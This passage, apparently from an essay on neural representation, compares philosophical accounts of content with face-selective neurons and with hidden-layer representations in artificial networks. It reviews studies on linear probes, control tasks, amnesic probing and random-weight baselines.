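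The opposition is more substantial in some areas. Richmond describes a debate over the motor cortex. Some researchers look for neurons tuned to features of movements, while others model the whole area as a dynamical system, whose present state generates the next and so produces commands to muscles. Researchers can settle this debate by comparing the models' predictions. In face patches, descriptions in terms of facial features have so far predicted responses well.

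### Defining content by what one can recover

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define what a pattern represents by what someone can recover from it, whatever caused it. Let E(x) be the population state that an input x evokes, and let R be a readout, which may be a computer program or a person's own report. Then

**h** represents s if R(**h**) = s

Many different states can represent the same thing on this definition. To allow for error, Onoo and colleagues add a reference T(x), the true answer for each input. The state misrepresents when

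R(E(x)) ≠ T(x)

provided that the system can give correct answers to at least two inputs whose true answers differ. (Without that proviso, a broken gauge stuck on one value would count as representing something.) If someone looks at a rope and reports a snake, R gives "snake" while T gives "rope". The same scheme covers the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear unequal. It is less tidy for dreams. For a sleeper who dreams of a dog, Onoo and colleagues set the true answer to "no stimulus", which makes the dream a misrepresentation by their own formula, but they say that strictly it isn't one.

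They tested how many states can represent one input. They gave 64 photographs to VGG19, a network trained to classify images, took the activation pattern from a hidden layer and added random noise. An algorithm then searched for an image whose activation pattern was as close as possible to the noisy one. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the altered pattern. In the early layers, they could recover an image almost perfectly at a distance of 0.7. The correlation at that distance is 0.3, so by their formula the noise has about ten times the variance of the original pattern (1/0.3² − 1 ≈ 10).

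| Where they added the noise | Average greatest distance at which recovery still worked |
|---|---|
| The image's pixels, with no network | 0.32 |
| VGG19, start of first block | 0.81 |
| VGG19, start of third block | 0.73 |
| VGG19, start of fourth block | 0.40 |
| VGG19, start of fifth and last block | 0.11 |

For text, recovery was nearly perfect at distances of up to 0.7 in the lower layers of two language models, BERT and OPT-350m, but much poorer in GPT-2. Onoo and colleagues also found that in VGG19, correctly classified images tolerated more noise than misclassified ones, though they compared only eight of each.

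Averaging helps explain this tolerance. If 10,000 units each carry the same number, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, their average is off by only about 0.03. The early layers of VGG19 spread an image over many more numbers than it has pixels, so most random noise cancels in a similar way. A small change in a carefully chosen direction might do far more harm than a large random one. The distances in the table therefore describe how far a representation extends along random directions, and it may extend much less far along others.

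The experiments also don't separate what a pattern represents from what would cause it. The search returns the picture that would cause the activation pattern nearest to a noisy one, and the noisy pattern counts as representing that picture for this reason.

If the readout is this search, it recovers a picture of an outlet, which was the input, so there is no error. If the readout is a person's report of "face" and the true answer is "outlet", there is an error. But if the experimenter had defined the true answer as "looks like a face", the same report would have been correct. The true answer, T, comes from outside both the brain and the definition, so Onoo and colleagues specify precisely what an error is relative to a standard without explaining what makes one standard the right one. In the 2025 abstract, they credit an "informational view" with handling misrepresentation. In the abstract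 of the conference version, *Readout Representation* (2026), they credit "an informational and teleological view" and mention downstream functions. Functions could supply T, but then the solution to the disjunction problem would depend on those functions.

### One response, several verdicts

We can compare a face patch's response to an electrical outlet with its response to a photograph of a stranger, the usual stimulus in experiments on monkeys.

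| What settles the content | What the response is about | Outlet | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable causes | Anything that evokes it | Correct | Correct |
| What the patch was selected to respond to (Neander) | The visible layout of a face | Correct, if the layout is there | Correct |
| What its users needed (Millikan) | The presence of another animal | Error | Error |
| Resemblance, once function has selected faces | A face with certain proportions | Error | Correct about the proportions |
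| The purposes of a model (Richmond) | Whatever domain gives the best model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| A person's report (Onoo and colleagues) | What the person reports | Error, if the true answer is "outlet" | Depends on the chosen true answer |
| A search for the input (Onoo and colleagues) | The picture itself | Correct, if recovery works | Correct |

Millikan's row implies that nearly every trial in the monkey experiments is a misrepresentation. That isn't absurd, because photographs are a recent invention and they trigger a system that evolved to respond to live animals. But it suggests that Millikan and Neander are answering different questions. Neander's content is more useful for explaining how the patch sorts its inputs, because the patch responds only to the layout. To explain why a monkey threatens a picture, though, we have to mention the rival that the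 monkey took it to be. A scientist can use both contents, as long as they don't present a result about Neander's as a result about Millikan's.

The theories agree more about faces produced by an electrode than about a face seen in an outlet. When Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in a patient, he saw faces on objects that had none. Neither the layout of a face nor a person was there, so Neander and Millikan would both call the response an error, as would a structural theorist who had already tied the patch to faces. Only the theory that a pattern is about whatever reliably causes it has trouble here, because it has to add "or an electric current" to what the pattern represents and so count the response as correct.

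## Whether the same argument holds for hidden layers

None of the conditions on representation requires neurons or living tissue, so researchers can apply them unchanged to an artificial network.

1. A pattern of brain activity represents a feature if it carries information about the feature in a format that later stages can read, if those stages use the information, and if the pattern can be in error.
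2. Some activation patterns in the hidden layers of trained networks meet the same conditions.
3. The material doesn't matter: whatever meets the conditions represents the feature.
4. So those activation patterns represent features.

A looser version of the argument relies on the resemblance between network layers and brain areas. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, notes that activity in the early, intermediate and late layers of image classifiers is closely related to activity in V1, V4 and IT. The late layers matched recordings from IT well in how sparsely the population responds and how units are tuned for size, but differed considerably in the statistics of object selectivity. Such resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for representation. A network could represent faces in a way that no primate does, and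 a network that matched IT's statistics perfectly might have no later stage that used the information. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which is much easier to establish for some conditions than for others.

### Information is nearly free

In an ordinary trained image classifier, the input x determines the activation pattern **h** at each layer. The mutual information I(x;**h**) therefore equals the entropy H(**h**), so every layer carries information about x unless its activations are the same for every input. The condition for carrying information about a particular feature is only slightly harder to meet.

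It is more informative to ask how much irrelevant information a layer keeps. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) gives an upper limit. Let s be the category of the object in a picture, and n a nuisance feature that is independent of s. If **h** keeps everything that the picture reveals about s, then

I(n;**h**) ≤ I(x;**h**) − I(s;x)

Because s and n are independent, the bits **h** carries about s plus the bits it carries about n cannot exceed the bits it carries about the picture. With 1,000 equally common categories, identifying the category takes about 10 bits. A layer that carries 15 bits about the picture and identifies the category can therefore carry at most about 5 bits about the lighting.

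*A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) concludes that stacking layers helps, because a last layer that keeps all the information about the category will be less sensitive to nuisance features than earlier layers. It could also be equally sensitive, however, since a layer that recodes its input reversibly discards no information.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect nuisance features in the middle of a network. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, treat a picture **x** as a noisy copy of a template, which depends on the object's category c and a nuisance feature g, such as its position. A system can find the category by comparing the picture with every template and choosing the c that gives the highest value of

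max over g of (**w**_cg · **x** + b_cg)

where **w**_cg is the template for category c at position g. Comparing templates at every position is the operation called convolution. Taking the highest match over positions is called max pooling, and allowing for the object's absence adds the ReLU. These are the operations in one layer of a standard image network. To get a deep network, Patel and colleagues stack such models, with fine details at the bottom and the object's overall pose at the top.

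Each maximum passes on the quality of the best match but not its position. Fine variations should therefore drop out first, while middle layers still depend on coarser variations, much as ML/MF still depends on head view and AM hardly does. But the correspondence is exact only if the weights obey the model's constraints. Patel and colleagues drop those constraints to get ordinary networks, so those networks do not necessarily perform this inference. On handwritten digits, the model trained two to three times faster than comparable networks and reached similar accuracy. This shows that the model is a workable way to recognise objects, but it is weak evidence about what other networks do.

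### What training guarantees about format

An image classifier ends with a linear readout. It multiplies the last hidden layer's activations by a table of weights, adds constants, and chooses the category with the highest score. It prefers "cat" to "dog" when

(**w**_cat − **w**_dog) · **h** + (b_cat − b_dog) > 0

A classifier's linear output layer separates two categories with a hyperplane. If the network never confuses cats with dogs, their activation patterns in the last hidden layer must therefore be linearly separable. This property follows from the design of a successful classifier, whereas neuroscientists have to discover whether inferotemporal cortex has it.

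The guarantee covers pairs of categories, and doesn't ensure that one threshold can separate a category from all the others. For example, a layer might have a single unit, h, and three categories with scores −h, 0.5 and h. The network then assigns the states −1, 0 and 1 to the first, second and third categories. No threshold on h separates the second category from the other two, because it lies between them. The network also has to succeed on new pictures. If the layer has more units than there are training pictures, success on those pictures alone means little, since by Cover's count a hyperplane could reproduce almost any labelling of them.

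A network's success at classification guarantees only that a linear readout of its last hidden layer can find the categories in the training labels. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many of the photographs contain faces, but "face" is not one of the categories, so AlexNet's success doesn't guarantee that a linear readout can find faces in its last hidden layer.

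Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured how separability changes from layer to layer, using manifold capacity (roughly, the number of separable objects per unit). They passed photographs from sets of 50 ImageNet categories through AlexNet. The manifolds' dimension fell from over 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer, and their radius fell from over 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. According to the approximate formula for capacity, these changes raise it from about 0.02 to 0.13 objects per unit. Most of the improvement came in the last layers, and VGG-16, a deeper network, reached a higher capacity than AlexNet.

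Two controls suggest that training caused capacity to improve across the layers. Capacity hardly improved when the researchers gave the same architecture random weights, and it didn't improve at all when they kept the trained network but shuffled the photographs among the categories.

Wakhloo (2022) refined the theory in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* by including correlations between manifolds in the calculation of capacity, rather than correcting for them beforehand. For spherical manifolds, correlated centres have the same effect as moving the manifolds closer together, and correlated axes have the same effect as shrinking them.

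Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky tested categories that the networks had not learned. A simple readout could learn new kinds of object from a few examples when it received activations from a trained network, but did poorly with a random network or raw pixels. So the format can be useful beyond the trained categories. But the new categories were still kinds of object in photographs, and the result may not extend to very different concepts. The researchers also found that the dimension of object manifolds increases greatly in a trained network's early layers before shrinking, whereas in macaque brains it stays low in both V4 and IT.

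### Use, when every weight is known

Sadagopan and colleagues could silence less than half of one face patch, and only approximately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can observe an artificial network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change the activity at any point.

At the last hidden layer, algebra can sometimes show that a network doesn't use a feature, more conclusively than any experiment on a brain could. AlexNet's last hidden layer has 4,096 units and its output has 1,000 scores. If W is the matrix of output weights, any change **d** to the layer's activations for which W**d** = 0 leaves every score the same. At least 4,096 − 1,000 = 3,096 independent directions have this property. If a feature affected the activations only along these directions, an experimenter might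 decode it perfectly, but it could have no effect on the output.

The argument is harder to make for earlier layers because the stages after them are nonlinear. Silencing a whole layer is uninformative because, in a simple chain of layers, everything passes through each one. It would be like silencing both retinas. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposes reducing the information about one feature, leaving the activation pattern otherwise unchanged, and seeing whether the output gets worse.

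Even with exact control, the rest of the system can react when part of it is silenced, as it did in songbirds. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite an example from language models. After researchers switched off some components, later ones partly compensated, by an amount that varied from one input to another. It is easier to test whether a network uses a pattern than whether a brain does, but the effect of an intervention still needs interpretation.

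### Training as a source of function

To train a network, engineers choose a loss L, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. At each step, the training program changes every weight w by a small amount that should reduce the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. A trained weight has its value because of how earlier values affected the loss. Philosophers base functions on this kind of history, which also includes natural selection and learning. Harding notes that the relevant task is easier to specify for a network than for an animal, because engineers wrote down the objective.

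A network that outputs "face" for a picture labelled "outlet" is wrong by the objective that shaped its weights. Hidden units have no labels of their own, so any function they have must come from what they contribute to the output. AlexNet had no face category, and Prince and colleagues' experiment suggests that its units that respond to faces may have the function of helping to recognise trombones. If so, their response to an outlet that looks like a face isn't obviously an error.

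Like natural selection, training doesn't settle whether a network represents a face or the layout of a face. If the two always occurred together in the training pictures, tracking either would have given the same loss. Engineers can add pictures of outlets and train again, which isn't possible with evolution, but the new network may learn something different, so its behaviour doesn't reveal what the original represented.

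Developers usually train language models to predict text, then tune them with different objectives. The models can also pick up a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this is the kind of learning that creates functions. Harding avoids these complications by specifying the task in advance, as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are.

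### Face-selective units without training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) provide a hard case for all four conditions in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They gave AlexNet random weights, removed its classification layers, and showed it grey-scale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They matched the pictures for brightness, contrast, size and position.

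Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures. At the threshold the researchers used, at most about 43 would be expected by chance. The units also responded more to faces in four new sets of pictures, and they were about as selective as neurons in monkey IT. Some responded similarly to faces seen from different viewpoints, and others responded similarly to mirror-image views, like cells in the face patch AL.

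The units clearly carry information about faces. To test whether that information is easy to read, Baek and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell faces from other pictures. It did almost as well with 465 face-selective units as with the whole layer. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that random weights hardly improve capacity, because telling faces from a few other things is much less demanding than separating many objects in arbitrary ways. Faces may also be unusually easy to distinguish. Baek and colleagues found selective units for only 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and found more units for categories whose activation patterns formed tighter clusters.

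The untrained network does not meet the condition of use. Baek and colleagues write that it can detect faces, but a classifier that they added and trained on labelled pictures does the detecting. If they had kept AlexNet's classification layers and given those random weights too, silencing the face-selective units would have changed the output without making it worse, because the output would have served no purpose. A causal effect on later stages is therefore not enough to count as use.

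Nothing selected or trained the units to respond to faces, so they have no such purpose and make no error when they respond to an electrical outlet. They are the closest real equivalent of the imagined monkey that came together by chance a moment ago. Attaching a trained classifier might change this on Millikan's view, because a later stage would then rely on the units to find faces. It would not change this on Neander's view, which depends on how the mechanism that produces the response came about, because that origin would still be random.

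If random wiring can produce face-selective units, finding face-selective neurons in a newborn monkey would not show that natural selection shaped their connections for faces. The neurons might acquire the function of detecting faces later, if experience preserved them because they responded to faces.

Baek and colleagues tried something like this by training the network on different sets of photographs. The units became less selective for faces after training on photographs without recognisable faces, and also after training on ordinary ImageNet, which contains faces but has no label for them. When they added face pictures to the training set, selectivity rose. There were fewer face-selective units than before training, but a classifier could detect faces better from their activity. Training seems to have sharpened strongly selective units and eliminated weak ones, and that kind of history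 could give the remaining units a function.

### What changes in language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. (Some models, such as BERT, fill gaps in a sentence instead.) Most language models keep a running list of numbers for each position in the text, called the residual stream. The components of each layer read this state and add their results to it:

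**h**_next = **h** + what the layer's components add

Later layers can read what earlier layers wrote, and so can components processing later words. So most of the network has no single downstream readout. One component's weights may extract a feature that another's do not, and information may go unused for many layers before a component reads it. Claims that information is "usable" or "used" therefore need to specify by which component and for which task.

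In a language model, only the state used to calculate the final scores has a guarantee like the one for an image classifier's last hidden layer. Harding uses the sentence "The man with the children [gap] at us". If the model correctly prefers "waves" to "wave", the final state at the gap must be on the "waves" side of the hyperplane where the two words score equally. If the model gets such choices right across many sentences, a linear readout can tell from that state whether the subject is singular, at least for that verb. The argument does not extend to earlier layers, the state at the word "man", or concepts that don't affect which word comes next.

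Another difference is that a face patch receives signals that began as light from a face, while a language model receives text that people wrote. An activation pattern in the model might represent a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, or a property of the world, such as whether the person described has a beard. According to Harding, some philosophers think a state can get its meaning from its role among the model's other states. Many of them add that referring to the world also requires something outside the model, such as a causal connection with things or a task that involves them. Harding mostly considers properties of text, for which the problem is simpler.

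In 2017, Radford and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a unit that was an excellent indicator of whether a review was positive. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. But the unit's accuracy is measured against how people label the text, and a sarcastic or paid writer might not feel the sentiment in the label. The unit could be tracking the writer's state of mind or only the tone of the review, just as neural activity could represent a face or only its image.

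### Four proposals for networks

Harding proposes that activation patterns represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and a pattern can misrepresent the property. Here "pattern" means the whole set of activations over the task's inputs, because a single activation vector carries information only relative to some way of decoding it.

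A researcher can test whether a hidden layer carries information about a property by training a classifier on its activations. The researcher can test whether the network uses that information by changing the activations so that every plausible decoder becomes less certain about the property, then checking whether performance falls. Harding leaves open which decoders are plausible, but suggests counting only linear ones, and only the smallest that work. An internal state misrepresents the input if it leads later stages to treat the input as having a property it lacks. For example, a model might judge "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb.

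*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the account less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. Millikan's beaver shows that this can happen, since its false alarms are part of a successful strategy. But those alarms are still false, and Harding says only that misrepresentation typically makes performance worse.

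Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's three criteria but test the third differently. They take information about a property from the activations for one input, insert it into the activations for another, and see whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the second input for one with the property. This is a good test of control but is less informative about ordinary errors, because the experimenter produces the mistake, as an electrode does when it makes a patient see a face. The test also assumes a standard by which the model's response counts as a mistake.

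The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give starts from the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera in a living room, and its network's hidden state contains a "world model" if a simple function recovers the robot's position on a floor plan. If α turns the world into camera data, f₁ computes the hidden state, and g is the simple function, then

φ(world) = g(f₁(α(world)))

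where φ gives the true position on the plan. Both g and φ must be simple, since a complicated enough function could find almost anything. The researchers call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the position directly from the camera data. This matters for language, because a table of which words occur near each other already contains a rough linear map of some facts about gender and geography.

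The word "learned" is slightly misleading. In the earlier two-unit example, no linear readout could find the face until a third unit computed a AND b. A layer that included such a unit would pass this test even if its weights were random. The full proposal adds conditions called "emergent" and "causal", and the causal condition brings it closer to Harding's. But the researchers choose φ, just as Onoo and colleagues choose the true answer T. The definition can therefore detect a mismatch with the world, but it doesn't explain why the network should have matched φ.

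Hu and colleagues offer steps for inference instead of a definition. They say researchers should check how much a result depends on how it was measured, treat their choice of what to study (a unit, a direction, a group of components) as a hypothesis, and distinguish information they can decode from information the system uses. After showing that a component has an effect, researchers should find out what it does, how it works with other components, and which parts of the explanation hold in other networks or conditions.

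An experiment on mice shows why organisation needs a separate test. While a mouse waited to make a movement, researchers briefly silenced an area of motor cortex that was preparing the movement. The area's activity soon returned to its previous course when they silenced it in one hemisphere, but did not recover before the wait ended when they silenced it in both. The researchers needed both results to establish that either hemisphere could keep the plan and restore it in the other.

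The untrained face-selective units show where the proposals differ.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Verdict on the untrained units |
|---|---|---|
| Harding | Information, use in a task, possible misrepresentation | No in the bare network; plausibly yes once a trained face classifier is attached |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | The same, with inserted information as the test of misrepresentation | The same |
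| Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | A simple map from the hidden state to a simplified world, and none from the input | "Learned" only if an equally simple readout of the pixels fails |
| Hu and colleagues | Separate evidence for information, use, role and organisation | The information is there, but the bare network has no task that uses it |

Harding's verdict changes when someone attaches a classifier, even though the units stay the same. It is reasonable for the verdict to depend on which system the claim is about, because only the larger system, with the classifier, can detect faces and make mistakes about them. Critics of task-relative accounts may still see this dependence as a defect.

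## What a successful linear probe shows

Harding's test for information requires a classifier trained on a layer's activations. Most researchers use a linear probe, the counterpart of the linear decoders that neuroscientists fit to firing rates. Inferring a representation from a working probe has much the same weakness as the decoder's dictum. But artificial networks allow comparisons that brains don't, including one with an untrained network that has the same architecture.

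### How researchers build a probe

Researchers start with a trained network and freeze its weights. They run many inputs through it, record the activation pattern **h** that each one evokes at a chosen layer, and label every input with the feature of interest, such as whether the person in a photograph is smiling. They then fit weights **w** and a constant b so that

ẑ = **w** · **h** + b

comes as close as possible to the labels. For a yes-or-no feature, a threshold on ẑ gives the answer. For a feature with many values, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes one weighted sum per value and picks the largest. Finally, the researchers test the probe on inputs that they held back, because a wide layer lets it fit almost any labels in training.

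For numerical features, the usual score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of ẑ) / (variance of z)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in a language model's word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The pattern is less general than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues popularised the general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space.

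The weak form of this hypothesis is only that a linear readout can recover a feature from a layer. In stronger forms, the network itself computes with the feature's direction, so that later stages read the feature along it. Many papers instead use "weak" and "strong" to distinguish claims about some features from claims about all features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, defines the strong form as covering all or the vast majority of features. It also lists other properties a direction might have, such as being orthogonal to other features' directions.

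The claim that networks represent all features as single directions is probably false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some recurrent networks store a word's position in concentric layers. The circles are weaker evidence than they seem, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that they can also emerge when a network compresses features that have one direction each. The claim that some features are single directions is too weak to be refuted. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature, set of inputs and tolerated error for every claim. They also want researchers to specify whether the feature is merely readable or whether changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe can show that a feature is readable, but not that changing it has this effect.

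A probe's weights give a direction for reading a feature, but the direction for changing it may be different, as the identity-and-pose example showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the two directions transform differently under a change of coordinates. If the change turns **h** into A**h**, a vector **v** that an experimenter adds to alter the feature becomes A**v**, while the probe's weights **w** become **w**A⁻¹.

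The best-known proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to a language model's final layer, but probes tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Probes that memorise

Early critics worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on the language model ELMo. Their probes had to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

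A linear probe on ELMo's first layer correctly predicted 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random tags, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

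*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so an ideal solver would only need to memorise each word's tag. Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes with a version better suited to the case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning succeed when researchers patch them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes beat this control.

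The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property can be read from the network's activity, but selectivity is not evidence about whether the network uses it.

### Information that the network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as with networks trained on mixed tenses. (These probes had a small hidden layer of their own.)

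Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers used random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense could help. In an artificial version of the task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

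Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how removing the information a probe detects affects the word predictions of BERT, a language model. They trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states and removed the directions that the probe used. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from what remained.

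| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

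A probe could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing the information about them did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to tell us much.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. So phrase boundaries may matter a little after all. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries at an earlier stage, though they can still be read at the end.

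### Why random networks pass

All these studies assumed that the network had learned something. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe would also succeed on a wide enough network with random weights.

Imagine an endless supply of random units, each of which computes a fixed nonlinear function ψ of the input x. Many smooth features can be written as an average over this supply, with a suitable weight β for each unit:

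z(x) = average of β × ψ(x)

A layer with d random units is a sample from the supply. A probe can estimate z by averaging the weighted responses of those d units, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinion from a sample of voters. The expected squared error is at most

K²B² / d

where K limits how strongly any unit responds, and B limits the typical size of the weights, which are larger for features that are hard to build from these units. Doubling the width halves the bound, so it can be made as small as one likes without any training. Extra nonlinear dimensions make features separable, as the third unit did in the face-and-lighting example, and it doesn't matter that nobody chose them for the purpose.

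### Reversing the regression

Kutluozen and colleagues then define what many people hope a successful probe has found. They call the numbers that generate a picture, such as the positions of the objects in it, its latents. A network is a *linear world model* of the latents **z** if its activations have the form

**h** = W**z** + **μ** + **ε**

Here the latents are rescaled to be uncorrelated with variance 1, **μ** is constant, and **ε** is the part of the activations with no linear relation to the latents. The variance of **ε** must be at most σ² times the variance of W**z**, and a small σ² means a nearly perfect linear world model. This definition is much stricter than Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a "world model", because the latents must account for most of the activity as well as being readable from it.

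Their main diagnostic, reverse predictivity, uses the latents to predict the activations:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖**h** − W_rev**z** − **μ**‖² / E‖**h** − E**h**‖²

E denotes an average over inputs, and W_rev and **μ** are the best-fitting weights and constants. The result is the share of the layer's variance that the latents explain linearly. Suppose k units copy k latents, each with variance 1, and M other units vary in ways uncorrelated with them, each with variance s². A forward probe is perfect, but

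reverse R² = k / (k + s²M)

With 2 latents and 98 other units of variance s² = 1, reverse R² is 0.02. If the standard deviation of the other units were a tenth as large, s² would be 0.01 and reverse R² would rise to 0.67, although a probe could read the latents exactly as well as before.

Reverse R² also has a ceiling. If the latents vary in r independent directions, they can explain at most as much of the activity's variance as its r largest principal components do. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

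Spectral concentration tests whether the latents lie in the leading components. The researchers rescale the top r components to equal variance and calculate what fraction of each, on average, is a linear function of the latents. Their remaining diagnostic tests whether a probe transfers to new conditions, as in the cross-condition test that Bernardi and colleagues applied to monkeys. A probe fitted to one kind of picture should also work on another.

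The diagnostics were tested on small simulated networks with two latents. The latents passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a network whose weights were either random or trained to report the latents. With random weights, forward R² reached about 1 once the network was roughly 100 units wide, while reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The table shows the results at 1,024 units. "New region" means latents further from the centre than any used to fit the probe.

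| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² in new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | Close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small during training. A readout needs large weights to recover a latent from a direction in which activity hardly varies, so the penalty pushes the latents into directions of high variance.

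At this width, the other two diagnostics distinguish random from trained networks much less sharply than reverse R² does. The network trained without weight decay generalised almost perfectly despite its lower reverse R². Kutluozen and colleagues expect directions from networks that fail the diagnostics to work less well for interventions under new conditions, but they haven't tested this.

### Pretrained vision models

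For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and used their 12 position coordinates as latents. They also used standard artificial image sets and photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Each cell below gives the result for a pretrained network, then for the same architecture with random weights. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned to match images with text.

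| Network and pictures | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, cartoon scenes | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 |
| CLIP, cartoon scenes | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| DINOv3, celebrity photographs | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
| DINOv3, single 3D shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 |

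On the scenes and photographs, pretraining clearly added structure that random weights lack, but the latents took up only about a third of the variance that they could have. Positions could be decoded better from larger versions of DINOv3, but they accounted for less of the network's variance. From the smallest version to the largest, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 and reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. This is to be expected of a general-purpose network that represents many other things too, and it's no reason to think that the larger network represents positions less well.

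The pattern reverses for the shapes. In a picture of one object against a plain background, simple features such as colour and size account for most of the variation in the raw pixels (reverse R² = 0.84). A random network that changes its input little can therefore score highly. The diagnostics can rule out a linear world model, but a high score doesn't establish that a network learned one. The choice of latents also matters. In two of six comparisons on such benchmarks, coding the same features differently changed which network had the higher reverse R².

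To test transfer, every scene was drawn in two styles, one underwater and one in the Wild West. With activations averaged over the whole picture, moving a probe from one style to the other lowered the correlation between decoded and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for random weights. The directions partly carried over, but their scale did not, so the probe needed recalibrating before its predictions were usable. Probes on CLIP with random weights transferred almost as well as probes on pretrained CLIP.

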